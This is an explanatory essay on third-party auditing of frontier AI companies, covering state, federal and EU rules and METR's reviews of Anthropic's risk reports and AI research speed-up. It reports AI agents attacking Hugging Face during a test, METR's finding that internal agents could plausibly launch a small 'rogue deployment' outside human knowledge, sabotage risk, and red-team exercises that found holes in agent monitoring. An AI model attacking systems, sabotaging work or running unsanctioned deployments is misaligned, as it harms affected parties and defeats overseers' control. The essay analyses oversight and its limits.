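Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, requires frontier developers to have an independent third party audit them every year, and sets rules on access, record-keeping and publication, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, describes the audits as compliance audits and says they begin in 2028.

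A compliance audit is easy to pass if the company's own framework is lax. Yearly audits are also slow for this industry. OpenAI released three major models between April and September 2026, so a yearly auditor would have examined at least some of them after release. Neither the Transparency Coalition nor Tam mentions a power to hold back a model after a bad audit.

California has started with rules for auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9, 2026, and neither requires developers to undergo an audit, according to a law firm's guide on Mondaq. From January 2029, AB 1405 will bar unregistered auditors from auditing the controls that companies need to comply with state law. Registered auditors may not review their own earlier work, or take on an audit where a financial or business interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. SB 813 adds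 a voluntary higher tier, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), for auditors who show the state that they can assess AI risks.

California's AB 1405 requires auditors to report whether the company followed its internal safety standards and to list remedies for any deficiencies. But the bill's penalties apply to auditors, and a company that ignores the remedies breaches no new duty under the two laws.

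Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26, signed on September 18, brought forward some of the deadlines and told a state agency to consult national experts on stronger measures. These include placing IVOs inside frontier companies, having them verify safety frameworks and risk assessments, and creating a government-verified "kill switch" for frontier models. The agency's recommendations were due by November 16, but making them binding would probably require another law.

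New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Like California's SB 53, it relies on published safety frameworks and incident reports and doesn't require an annual outside audit. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system for auditors, and the Transparency Coalition expects a bill in early 2027 if that proceeds as planned.

None of these states has a full comply-or-explain rule for release decisions. SB 53 has a limited version, which requires a large developer to publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing its safety framework. Extending this to audit findings would take fairly little work. The company with the hacking model would have to write down why it trusted its own tests over the auditor's, and the next auditor could check whether those reasons had proved correct.

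### The EU's power to withdraw a model

In the European Union, companies choose their evaluators, but a public body can overrule the company. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) gives companies a voluntary way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models, in addition to running their own tests. The evaluators test the model itself, so they can directly challenge claims about what it can do.

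The Code allows a company to go without external evaluators if its model is similar to one already judged safe enough, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Finding none is a real possibility because only a few dozen suitable organisations exist, and this second exemption gives companies little reason to help the field grow.

Under the Code, evaluators can't stop a release, but the company must report on the model and its risks to the European Commission's AI Office. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these powers since August 2026.

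The Commission doesn't approve models before release, so if it disagreed with the company about the hacking model, it would probably be trying to withdraw a product that people had already used for weeks. Withdrawal can protect future victims, but it works much less well for a model whose weights anyone can download. The EU also couldn't easily act against a model that a company used only inside its American offices.

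### Two audits in the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American plan is the *FRONTIER Act*, a House bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It would require a yearly audit of whether a company follows its own framework and, for the largest companies, a continuing assessment of whether the framework and safeguards are good enough.

The compliance audit would apply to developers with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years. Each developer would choose and pay its auditor but couldn't tie the payment to the result, and neither could hold a financial interest in the other. This would rule out Goodfire as Anthropic's auditor, because Anthropic has a stake in it, but might not rule out Accenture.

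The company would have to publish a redacted report within 30 days. Failing to follow the framework would itself break the law, so a finding of noncompliance could support a lawsuit seeking up to $1 million per violation per day and a court order to comply. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks, making it harder for a company to pass by writing itself easy rules.

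The adequacy assessment would cover developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years. Each would hire an IVO licensed by the Under Secretary. At least every six months, the IVO would send a report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time. The company couldn't soften the final report before the government saw it, although it might still try to influence the IVO earlier. The assessment would also cover models used only internally, such as the unreleased one that helped break into Hugging Face.

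The bill counts mitigation as acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is an odd test for a safety assessor. Suppose a model is expected to bring $100 billion in benefits and carries an expected loss of $20 billion, which a cheap safeguard would cut to $1 billion. The model would pass even without the safeguard. The verifier also has to judge forecasts of the benefits, and the company would presumably supply most of those forecasts.

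The bill does give verifiers a strong reason to be honest, because one that wrongly reassures a company can lose its whole business. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's license if the models it verified turn out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the company didn't make. This threat depends on the government's ability to discover the failure, however. It could also push verifiers to list every conceivable fault to protect themselves. And if only three or four IVOs existed, an Under Secretary might hesitate to revoke a license.

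### When the bill would allow a shutdown

If an IVO decided that a model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable on a new finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, and the company could appeal to the courts. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully could bring criminal penalties.

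It isn't clear how close a disaster must be before this power applies. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in certain kinds of incident. On a literal reading, only the risk has to be present, and the harm could be years away. The hacking model might then qualify as soon as the company finished training it. A company's lawyers would surely argue that "imminent" means the disaster itself must be close.

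Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that has campaigned for the IVO system, seems to expect the narrower reading. It welcomed the bill but asked for a wider range of government tools, so that officials could push companies to close gaps early "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". The bill leaves later regulations to specify when corrective action becomes mandatory. If those regulations were weak, the company could keep selling the hacking model even if an IVO reported every six months that the model's safeguards were inadequate.

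The ordinary penalties might not change that. A company just over the threshold of $5 billion in revenue over three years earns about $4.6 million a day, so a $1 million daily fine would take more than a fifth of its revenue. For a company ten times the size, the same fine would take about 2%, which it might accept to stay ahead of a competitor.

The bill might also remove some audits. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on third-party auditing, transparency and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. Trahan's office names the laws in California, New York and Illinois as its targets. The bill's duty to get an adequacy assessment starts a year after the first suitable IVO is licensed. If Congress passed the bill and the administration was slow to license any IVOs, large companies could go a long time without that assessment, though they would still face the yearly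 compliance audit. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), a later summary, which Trahan released on November 19, would let states keep stricter laws. She had not published new bill text by November 26.

Obernolte told Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that he hoped for a hearing in November and thought the wider package might be ready for a vote in December. The bill was still not law in early December, and any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will then take over both chambers, with margins of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, and that states may still move faster than Congress.

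### Review by a government agency

Two other bills would give government more of the work. One, the American AI Security Act, from Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, and a company would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release.

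This would take the decision about the hacking model away from the company almost entirely, although the company could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. That rule protects companies from endless delay, but it would also let models through without a decision if the agency were understaffed. Thirty days is about 21 business days, barely more than the 20 that AEF-1 gives as a common minimum for an independent evaluation.

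The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system after a serious incident. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The break-in at Hugging Face began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released, so the bill might not have applied to the incident that prompted it.

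| Arrangement | What the auditor examines | Who appoints the auditor | What a bad finding triggers | Place on the ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Whether controls work as the company intended | Company | Report to a board committee, which oversees a fix | Advice |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Controls needed to comply with state law | Company, from registered auditors after 2028 | A list of remedies | Advice |
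| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | No compulsory outside audit | No one | Nothing specific to audits | Disclosure only |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Compliance with the law and the company's framework | Company | Publication | Legal duty to undergo an audit |
| EU Code of Practice and AI Act | The model's abilities and risks | Company; the Commission can appoint its own experts | Possible order to fix, restrict or withdraw the model | Power to block, mostly after release |
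| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit (bill) | Compliance with the company's framework | Company | Publication and possible fines | Legal duty to undergo an audit |
| FRONTIER Act, adequacy assessment (bill) | Whether framework and safeguards are good enough | Company, from licensed IVOs | Report to government; possible suspension if risk is imminent | Power to block in emergencies |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | Dangerous abilities | Government, through the NSA | Changes required before release | Power to block |

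In every arrangement that relies on private auditors, the company chooses its auditor, so auditor shopping remains possible even among firms licensed under the FRONTIER Act.

### Whether outside auditors should have the last word

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading AI companies, says in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessments "can complement – but do not replace – internal safety processes and corporate governance mechanisms". Outsiders can confirm the company's work, test its claims by other methods, or supply expertise it lacks. If a model's test results fall just short of a dangerous threshold, for instance, the Forum thinks it is useful for an outsider to repeat those tests.

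People who want stronger audits disagree with the Forum mainly over what happens when the outsider's repeat test puts the model above the threshold. In the Forum's account, developers decide when to bring in assessors and how deeply they look, and the assessors' results inform the company's decision. Nobody in the debate proposes that companies stop testing their own models, and the Forum has good reason to say that internal teams know their systems best.

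Some of the Forum's members now go further. OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Anthropic's Amodei has called for an agency that could block dangerous models. A company that wants to slow down may prefer a rule that also binds its competitors, because without one, a company with a strict auditor loses customers to competitors with more lenient auditors.

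Miranda Bogen directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a nonprofit, and used to lead responsible AI strategy at Meta. She argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", and cites the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation. Likewise, perfect testing in the invented chain still leaves three-quarters of the faults in place.

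CDT is also wary of the tests themselves. Its *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says there is little agreement about the key risks and how they might arise. This is a problem for anyone who wants an agency to have the power to block releases. METR could publish three very different estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol without endorsing any of them, but an agency deciding whether to allow a release would have to choose among them.

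An agency that can block models therefore needs a rule for uncertain cases. If the agency must prove that a model is dangerous, as the Secretary of Commerce would under the FRONTIER Act, most models whose safety is uncertain will go on sale. If the company must prove that its model is safe, most of them won't, and some harmless models will wait for months. A delay can also reduce safety, since both attackers and defenders of computer networks could use the hacking model.

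The Trump administration objects more generally to compulsory oversight. AP reports that Trump has encouraged "self-policing" and sees the industry as vital to global competition and the stock market. His order of June 2 sets up voluntary government access to models before release and says it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for every frontier developer, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee. Her argument is partly about timing, because a government that waits for clear evidence of danger may have to build its audit system when the models are hardest to understand.

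### Private verifiers or public officials

Gottheimer accepts that outside organisations can help developers, but says they lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. He has a strong case on weapons, where some of the relevant knowledge is classified. A private auditor can measure how well a model answers biology questions but may not know which answers would remove an attacker's last obstacle.

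The case is weaker for other risks. MeriTalk's account of Gottheimer's bill mentions cyberattacks and weapons but not deception by AI models or their escape from a company's control, which METR and Apollo Research have studied for years. Government would have to hire from the same small pool of experts, usually at lower salaries.

Andrew Freedman of Fathom argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law can. He wants competing private verifiers who can improve their methods and whose licenses a government can revoke. Competition could well improve the methods, but it could also reward leniency as long as companies choose their verifiers.

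The two approaches combine fairly well if private verifiers find the facts and a public body decides what to do about them. The FRONTIER Act divides the work this way for emergencies. The public body would still need enough technical staff to tell a good report from a bad one, but far fewer than it would need to test every model.

### Fears of capture and of a liability shield

A September paper that Bogen co-wrote warns of capture, in which an industry comes to control the people who oversee it, and of "regulatory moats", rules that protect large companies from smaller competitors. The Accord gives some reason to worry about capture, because its signatories will meet to write the standards that their own auditors may later apply. The FRONTIER Act largely avoids creating a regulatory moat, because its audits don't apply to developers that spend less than $1 billion.

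The paper also notes that industry proposals mostly concern catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, an IVO would have no duty to check whether a model had wrongly denied thousands of people a loan, because that would cause neither 50 deaths nor $1 billion in property damage in a single incident.

Others fear that companies will use audits mainly to defend themselves in court. Under SB 813, if someone sues a company over harm caused by its model, the fact that it had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. The guide on Mondaq suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, but notes that the provision's meaning is unclear.

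If it is right, a company could pay for a narrow audit by a friendly auditor and show the certificate to a jury. The protection would be worth most to the company with the most dangerous model, which expects the largest claims. But an audit can also hurt a company in court. If the auditor had warned that the hacking model's safeguards were weak, and the company had sold it anyway, the victims' lawyers could use the report against the company. Courts could encourage serious audits by giving a company credit only if the audit had covered the risk that caused the harm and the company had acted on the findings.

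## What audits with deep access have found

By early December 2026, outsiders had finished only a few audits that drew on substantial unpublished material. METR had carried out or joined nearly all of them, and most concerned Anthropic. METR usually agreed with Anthropic that the risk being assessed was low, but it also found mistakes in the company's reasoning. It came close to disagreeing about whether Anthropic had crossed one of its own capability thresholds.

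### Agreement about sabotage

In an October 2025 report, Anthropic argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR read the unredacted draft, sent written questions, interviewed employees and agreed.

METR also saw information that the public couldn't, such as how much effective computing power (raw computing power adjusted for better methods) had grown from one model to the next. Anthropic's argument depended on the new models being similar to older ones, so a large undisclosed increase would have weakened it.

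METR's review was useful to Anthropic even though their verdicts matched. METR's follow-up questions helped the company notice that its staff had misunderstood one another about how its training methods might make a model's chain of thought harder to monitor. Staff who suspected sabotage would probably check the chain of thought first.

In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, this time reading five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version. Later that month it published the results of a more practical exercise, listed in its *Updates*. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. An Anthropic employee had suggested the exercise.

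### A conclusion that outran its evidence

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It based this partly on a survey of its own staff. In May, METR accepted the conclusion but judged that the report didn't adequately support it.

METR thought the survey had too few participants, answer options that were too coarse, and badly framed questions. METR had also found in earlier research that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. In its summary of the survey, Anthropic mistakenly counted one person's blank answer as a "no".

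The missing answer would make little statistical difference. In a hypothetical survey where 15 randomly chosen employees all say that a model couldn't do their job, the share of all staff who think it could might still be as high as 18%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 14 answers, the limit is 19%. The small sample is a much bigger problem. But the public had only Anthropic's summary of the survey, so even a small error in it is a reason to want someone outside the company to see the answers.

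METR's more important objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up AI research before it could fully automate that research. Anthropic's next risk report, in August, included an estimate of such a speed-up. METR's criticism may have contributed to the change, though Anthropic might have added the estimate anyway as its research accelerated.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but wrote that it would probably have rejected it based on the original report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report of the model automating a key field.

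METR wrote two versions of its May review because Anthropic was going to revise its report. The original review covers the report as Anthropic first submitted it, and the updated one covers the changes METR expected Anthropic to make. METR recommends the original. Without it, Anthropic could have corrected its mistakes and the public would have seen a fairly mild review of a better report, with no record of those mistakes.

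### Four companies in one report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, also from May 2026, covered the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally in February and March. METR considered whether these agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but couldn't have made it highly robust against the companies' attempts to detect and stop it. It expected that to become easier for agents in the following months.

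None of the four companies had published a verdict for METR to check, so there is no disagreement to measure. Less than two months after the report came out, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test that OpenAI had set up. Because this happened in a test, it wasn't quite the danger METR had described, but it suggests that METR was worrying about the right kind of behaviour and that a published warning wasn't enough to prevent it.

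METR disclosed the concessions it made to get four competitors to take part. A company could leave the project without an announcement at any point before it approved the use of its unpublished information, so readers can't tell whether any others dropped out. Participants could also remove or anonymise information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only where it considered the removal highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

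METR also left out some unflattering claims it considered neither solid enough to defend nor central to its assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had influenced these choices. Yet comparison is one of the main things an audit of four companies could offer, since regulators and boards of directors would want to know whose monitoring was weakest. Fewer companies might have taken part, though, if METR had promised to disclose this.

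The companies did give up some control. METR sent them a draft of the public report only a week before publication, as a courtesy. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

### Just under two

METR's most revealing disagreement with a company was over a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet this threshold. A model could become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI could help double the pace at which the company's models improve.

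In the public version of its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2", according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speedup just below two and considered it more likely to be too high than too low. It then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

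METR read both versions of Anthropic's Risk Report and calculated from figures in the private one that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models hadn't.

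Anthropic's public statement, "not yet by a factor of 2", was literally true, since the estimate was 1.97. But that is only 1.5% below two, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate. A reader might easily have imagined 1.3 or 1.5. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

An outsider with only the public report could not have discovered this. To Anthropic's credit, its own staff wrote the more candid version, and the company gave it to an auditor who was likely to notice the difference.

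### How METR measured the speed-up

METR published a larger study of the same subject on the same day, November 5. As thezvi describes, Anthropic had given METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of gains in training efficiency, internal figures on computing power, staff numbers and spending on AI agents, counts of code changes, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld data it considered too sensitive.

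Two Anthropic researchers met with METR often to collect data, run analyses and comment on the work. METR believed nobody at the company knew more about measuring the speed-up. Their help probably saved METR from many misunderstandings, but it also meant METR learned to interpret Anthropic's data partly from Anthropic's employees.

METR's main public evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI developed. It combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number for each model. METR compared how quickly that number rose before and after October 2025:

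speed-up = (index points gained per year after October 2025) / (index points gained per year before)

The result was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR then also considered other evidence and estimated that by October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

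Unreleased models affected this result. METR got a higher figure than the speed-up of 1.7 that Anthropic had reported when it released Haiku 5.5, because METR included newer models, Infobae reported. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three recent models, the last of which finished training in September or October. Thezvi thinks someone looking only at released models could have argued that one of them, Mythos, was a sudden jump and that progress had otherwise continued at its old rate. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to thezvi.

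METR then had to work out why progress had accelerated. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but couldn't account for how long it had lasted. METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, but it considered that figure very uncertain.

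Anthropic's employees gave a far more dramatic picture. In informal polls on Slack, those using the strongest internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR regarded these polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's productivity isn't the same as a company's progress. Still, the two figures could be compatible. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the other 45% unchanged, the whole would take

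0.45 + 0.55/12 ≈ 0.50

of the original time, which is a doubling.

METR's estimate may be too high. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, and models may be improving more slowly at everything else. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. METR also said it might be underestimating future progress, since automating more research tasks could speed it up further. It found no obstacle likely to prevent further progress within 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the study and wasn't confident in that finding.

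### "About double" and "no doubling"

On September 22, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI, although thezvi notes that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x. Six weeks later, METR reported that progress had about doubled. Anthropic and METR measured different things, so their findings don't necessarily conflict.

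| | Anthropic's threshold for a doubling | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Old pace used for comparison | The pace expected without significant help from AI, and the fastest sustained pace seen without it | Anthropic's actual pace from March 2024 to October 2025 |
| Role of AI | Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling | Every cause counts, and METR estimates AI's share separately |
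| Future progress | The trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration | Not part of the estimate |
| Evidence | Anthropic may observe a doubling or expect one | Data up to October 2026, including unreleased models |

The role of AI makes the biggest difference. Suppose the old pace was 1 and today's is 2, and AI caused 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace today would be 1.2. AI has therefore multiplied the pace by

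2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7

This is well short of AI alone doubling the pace, even though progress has doubled and AI is the main reason. With the same 80% share, AI alone would have doubled the pace only if total progress were about 2.7 times as fast as before. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 includes 2.7 but is centred well below it.

Anthropic's written threshold requires only that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, which is less demanding than the phrase "attributable to AI" suggests. Most people would call 80% substantial, so METR's central estimate comes very close to meeting the threshold. The remaining doubt is mainly about which earlier pace to use for comparison and whether the acceleration will continue. Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' report alongside the policy and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

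METR's data ran to late October, so a model that finished training after Anthropic's September card could have raised METR's estimate. Anthropic's verdict may have been reasonable when it was written but out of date by November.

### The evidence that stayed private

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could share its overall conclusions freely, and it published a table listing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

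The missing material includes METR's analysis of possible obstacles to further progress, forecasts for future models, and most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. Readers can therefore see that Anthropic's scores rose faster after October 2025, but they have little basis for judging how much AI contributed to the acceleration, which is what the threshold depends on. METR said the public had to rely on its judgement more than it considered ideal.

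Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who argued that the details could help competitors go faster, is also the company's responsible scaling officer, ETV Bharat reported. He wrote that METR had complete independence to reach its own conclusions and that many of them matched his own. He called the redactions a trade-off and thought Anthropic had made the right choice, but said the company was still weighing the pros and cons.

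The redactions also hid evidence for a finding that was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had called in September for slower progress. But the company let METR publish that finding, so avoiding embarrassment was probably not their main purpose. Thezvi suggests Congress should get the full report, by subpoena if necessary. That would let someone outside the company judge McCandlish's argument without giving competitors the details.

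Anthropic had even greater power over a smaller METR review published on October 20, because it could have vetoed publication. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after hearing its comments. So a company may leave a review alone even when it has a veto, and it can remove most of the evidence without one. How much a company removes presumably depends on how much it minds people knowing what the auditor saw.

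### Anthropic changes its verdict

On November 10, five days after METR's reports, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. A prospectus describes a company to investors before it sells shares to the public. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

Anthropic based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. It could therefore reach the same result without accepting METR's estimate. In the Mythos 5.2 system card, dated the day before, it had written that it didn't think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true. But Anthropic doesn't specify in the prospectus which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

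METR's influence on the change is hard to judge. Anthropic had already warned investors on November 2 that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. METR had finished its work at the company four days earlier, so Anthropic's staff probably knew roughly what it would report, and that could have been enough to prompt the change. So could their own analysis of much of the same data, or the legal risk of misleading investors when the company was about to sell shares.

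In the October 26 version of its prospectus, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In the November 2 version, it added that this had already occurred. An outside auditor working from the same benchmark scores would face the same delay, because a model's scores come after the research that produces it. This delay is a good reason to let expectations count towards the threshold, even though outsiders find forecasts harder to check than results.

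Crossing the threshold should bring stronger safeguards. Under its policy, Anthropic plans to record critical AI development activity and use AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models. It also plans more ambitious security research and more systematic safety tests of its models. Anthropic said in the November prospectus that it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied.

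On November 30, Amodei published a second essay on pacing AI development. Anthropic would delay the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt.

It is also unclear whether METR's findings prompted the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic's original prospectus of October 26 had already reported delaying the pretraining of a new model by more than a month. It also objects that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. METR's embedded team might be able to check both dates if Anthropic gave it the relevant records and let it publish the answer.

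McCandlish had promised on November 5 that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the speed-up within weeks, covering its position on the threshold and new safety measures. The prospectus stated the position, and Amodei's essay described some of the measures. The analysis itself doesn't appear to have come out by early December, so readers still can't compare Anthropic's reasoning with METR's.

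### Results from OpenAI

OpenAI's embedded programme had only just begun by early December and doesn't appear to have published any findings by then. The earlier evidence from OpenAI comes from separate projects. In October 2025, METR published its recommendations on how OpenAI should test gpt-oss for dangerous abilities, together with OpenAI's follow-up. The three-week pilot in summer 2026 found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring, and the Hugging Face investigators corrected the company's explanation of why its agents had attacked.

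The pilot closely resembles METR's exercise at Anthropic in March. Both are among the clearest successes so far, perhaps because a working attack is hard to dispute. Neither required anyone to determine how dangerous a model was overall.

### How much a few volunteers can show

METR has now checked Anthropic's conclusions often enough to allow a rough comparison.

| METR's work | Anthropic's verdict | METR's verdict | What METR saw and the public didn't |
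|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage review, October 2025 | Very low but not negligible risk | Agreed | Growth in effective computing power between models |
| Review of automated research, May 2026 | Very low risk | Agreed, but found the evidence inadequate | Unpublished supporting material |
| Review of automated research, November 2026 | Low risk, with a speed-up below two | Low risk, but plausible that the threshold had been crossed | A private estimate just below two |
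| Study of the speed-up, November 2026 | No doubling attributable to AI, as of September | Progress about doubled, probably mostly because of AI | Scores of unreleased models and other internal data |

METR has not told Anthropic that a model Anthropic considered safe was too dangerous to use. That could be because the models were fairly safe, or because METR's methods would have missed the danger. Even a weak auditor would agree with a company whose models pose little risk, so METR's agreement with Anthropic is little evidence of how METR would handle a dangerous model. METR's criticisms are better evidence of its independence, because an auditor that only wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to have published them.

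The companies also volunteered, and they agreed to the subject of each audit. A company that expected a disastrous result could have declined, so these audits may give too favourable a picture of the industry. Google and Meta took part only in the four-company report. Because METR did nearly all the work, its separate reviews could all repeat the same mistake, such as overestimating how much a chain of thought reveals.

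There is also no comparison group, so nobody knows what Anthropic would have written in its August report, or decided in November, without METR's involvement. The company may have taken more care because it knew METR would read the private version, and this benefit wouldn't appear in a list of findings.

Anthropic could test this fairly cheaply. An outside body could randomly assign each chapter of its risk reports a deep or a light audit. Another team would later examine every chapter closely and count the remaining errors, since those in the lightly audited chapters might otherwise stay hidden. With only a few chapters per report, a clear answer would take years, but several companies could pool their results.

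In 2025, after METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report, Greenblatt said that a detailed report and an outside review with moderate access could probably give a reasonably accurate picture of current risk, if companies and their employees didn't "brazenly lie". He was less sure how well the process would work once the risks were large and companies were under more pressure. He also worried that a company might choose a bad or biased reviewer.

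The dispute over the speed-up partly tested Greenblatt's concern. Anthropic was preparing for what could be the largest share sale ever, and METR's finding bore directly on Anthropic's safety policy. METR's conclusions survived that pressure, but the public didn't see most of its best evidence. The case was easier than the one Greenblatt had in mind, because both sides agreed that the immediate risk was low and Anthropic had supplied the awkward figures itself. METR acknowledged in 2025 that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review.
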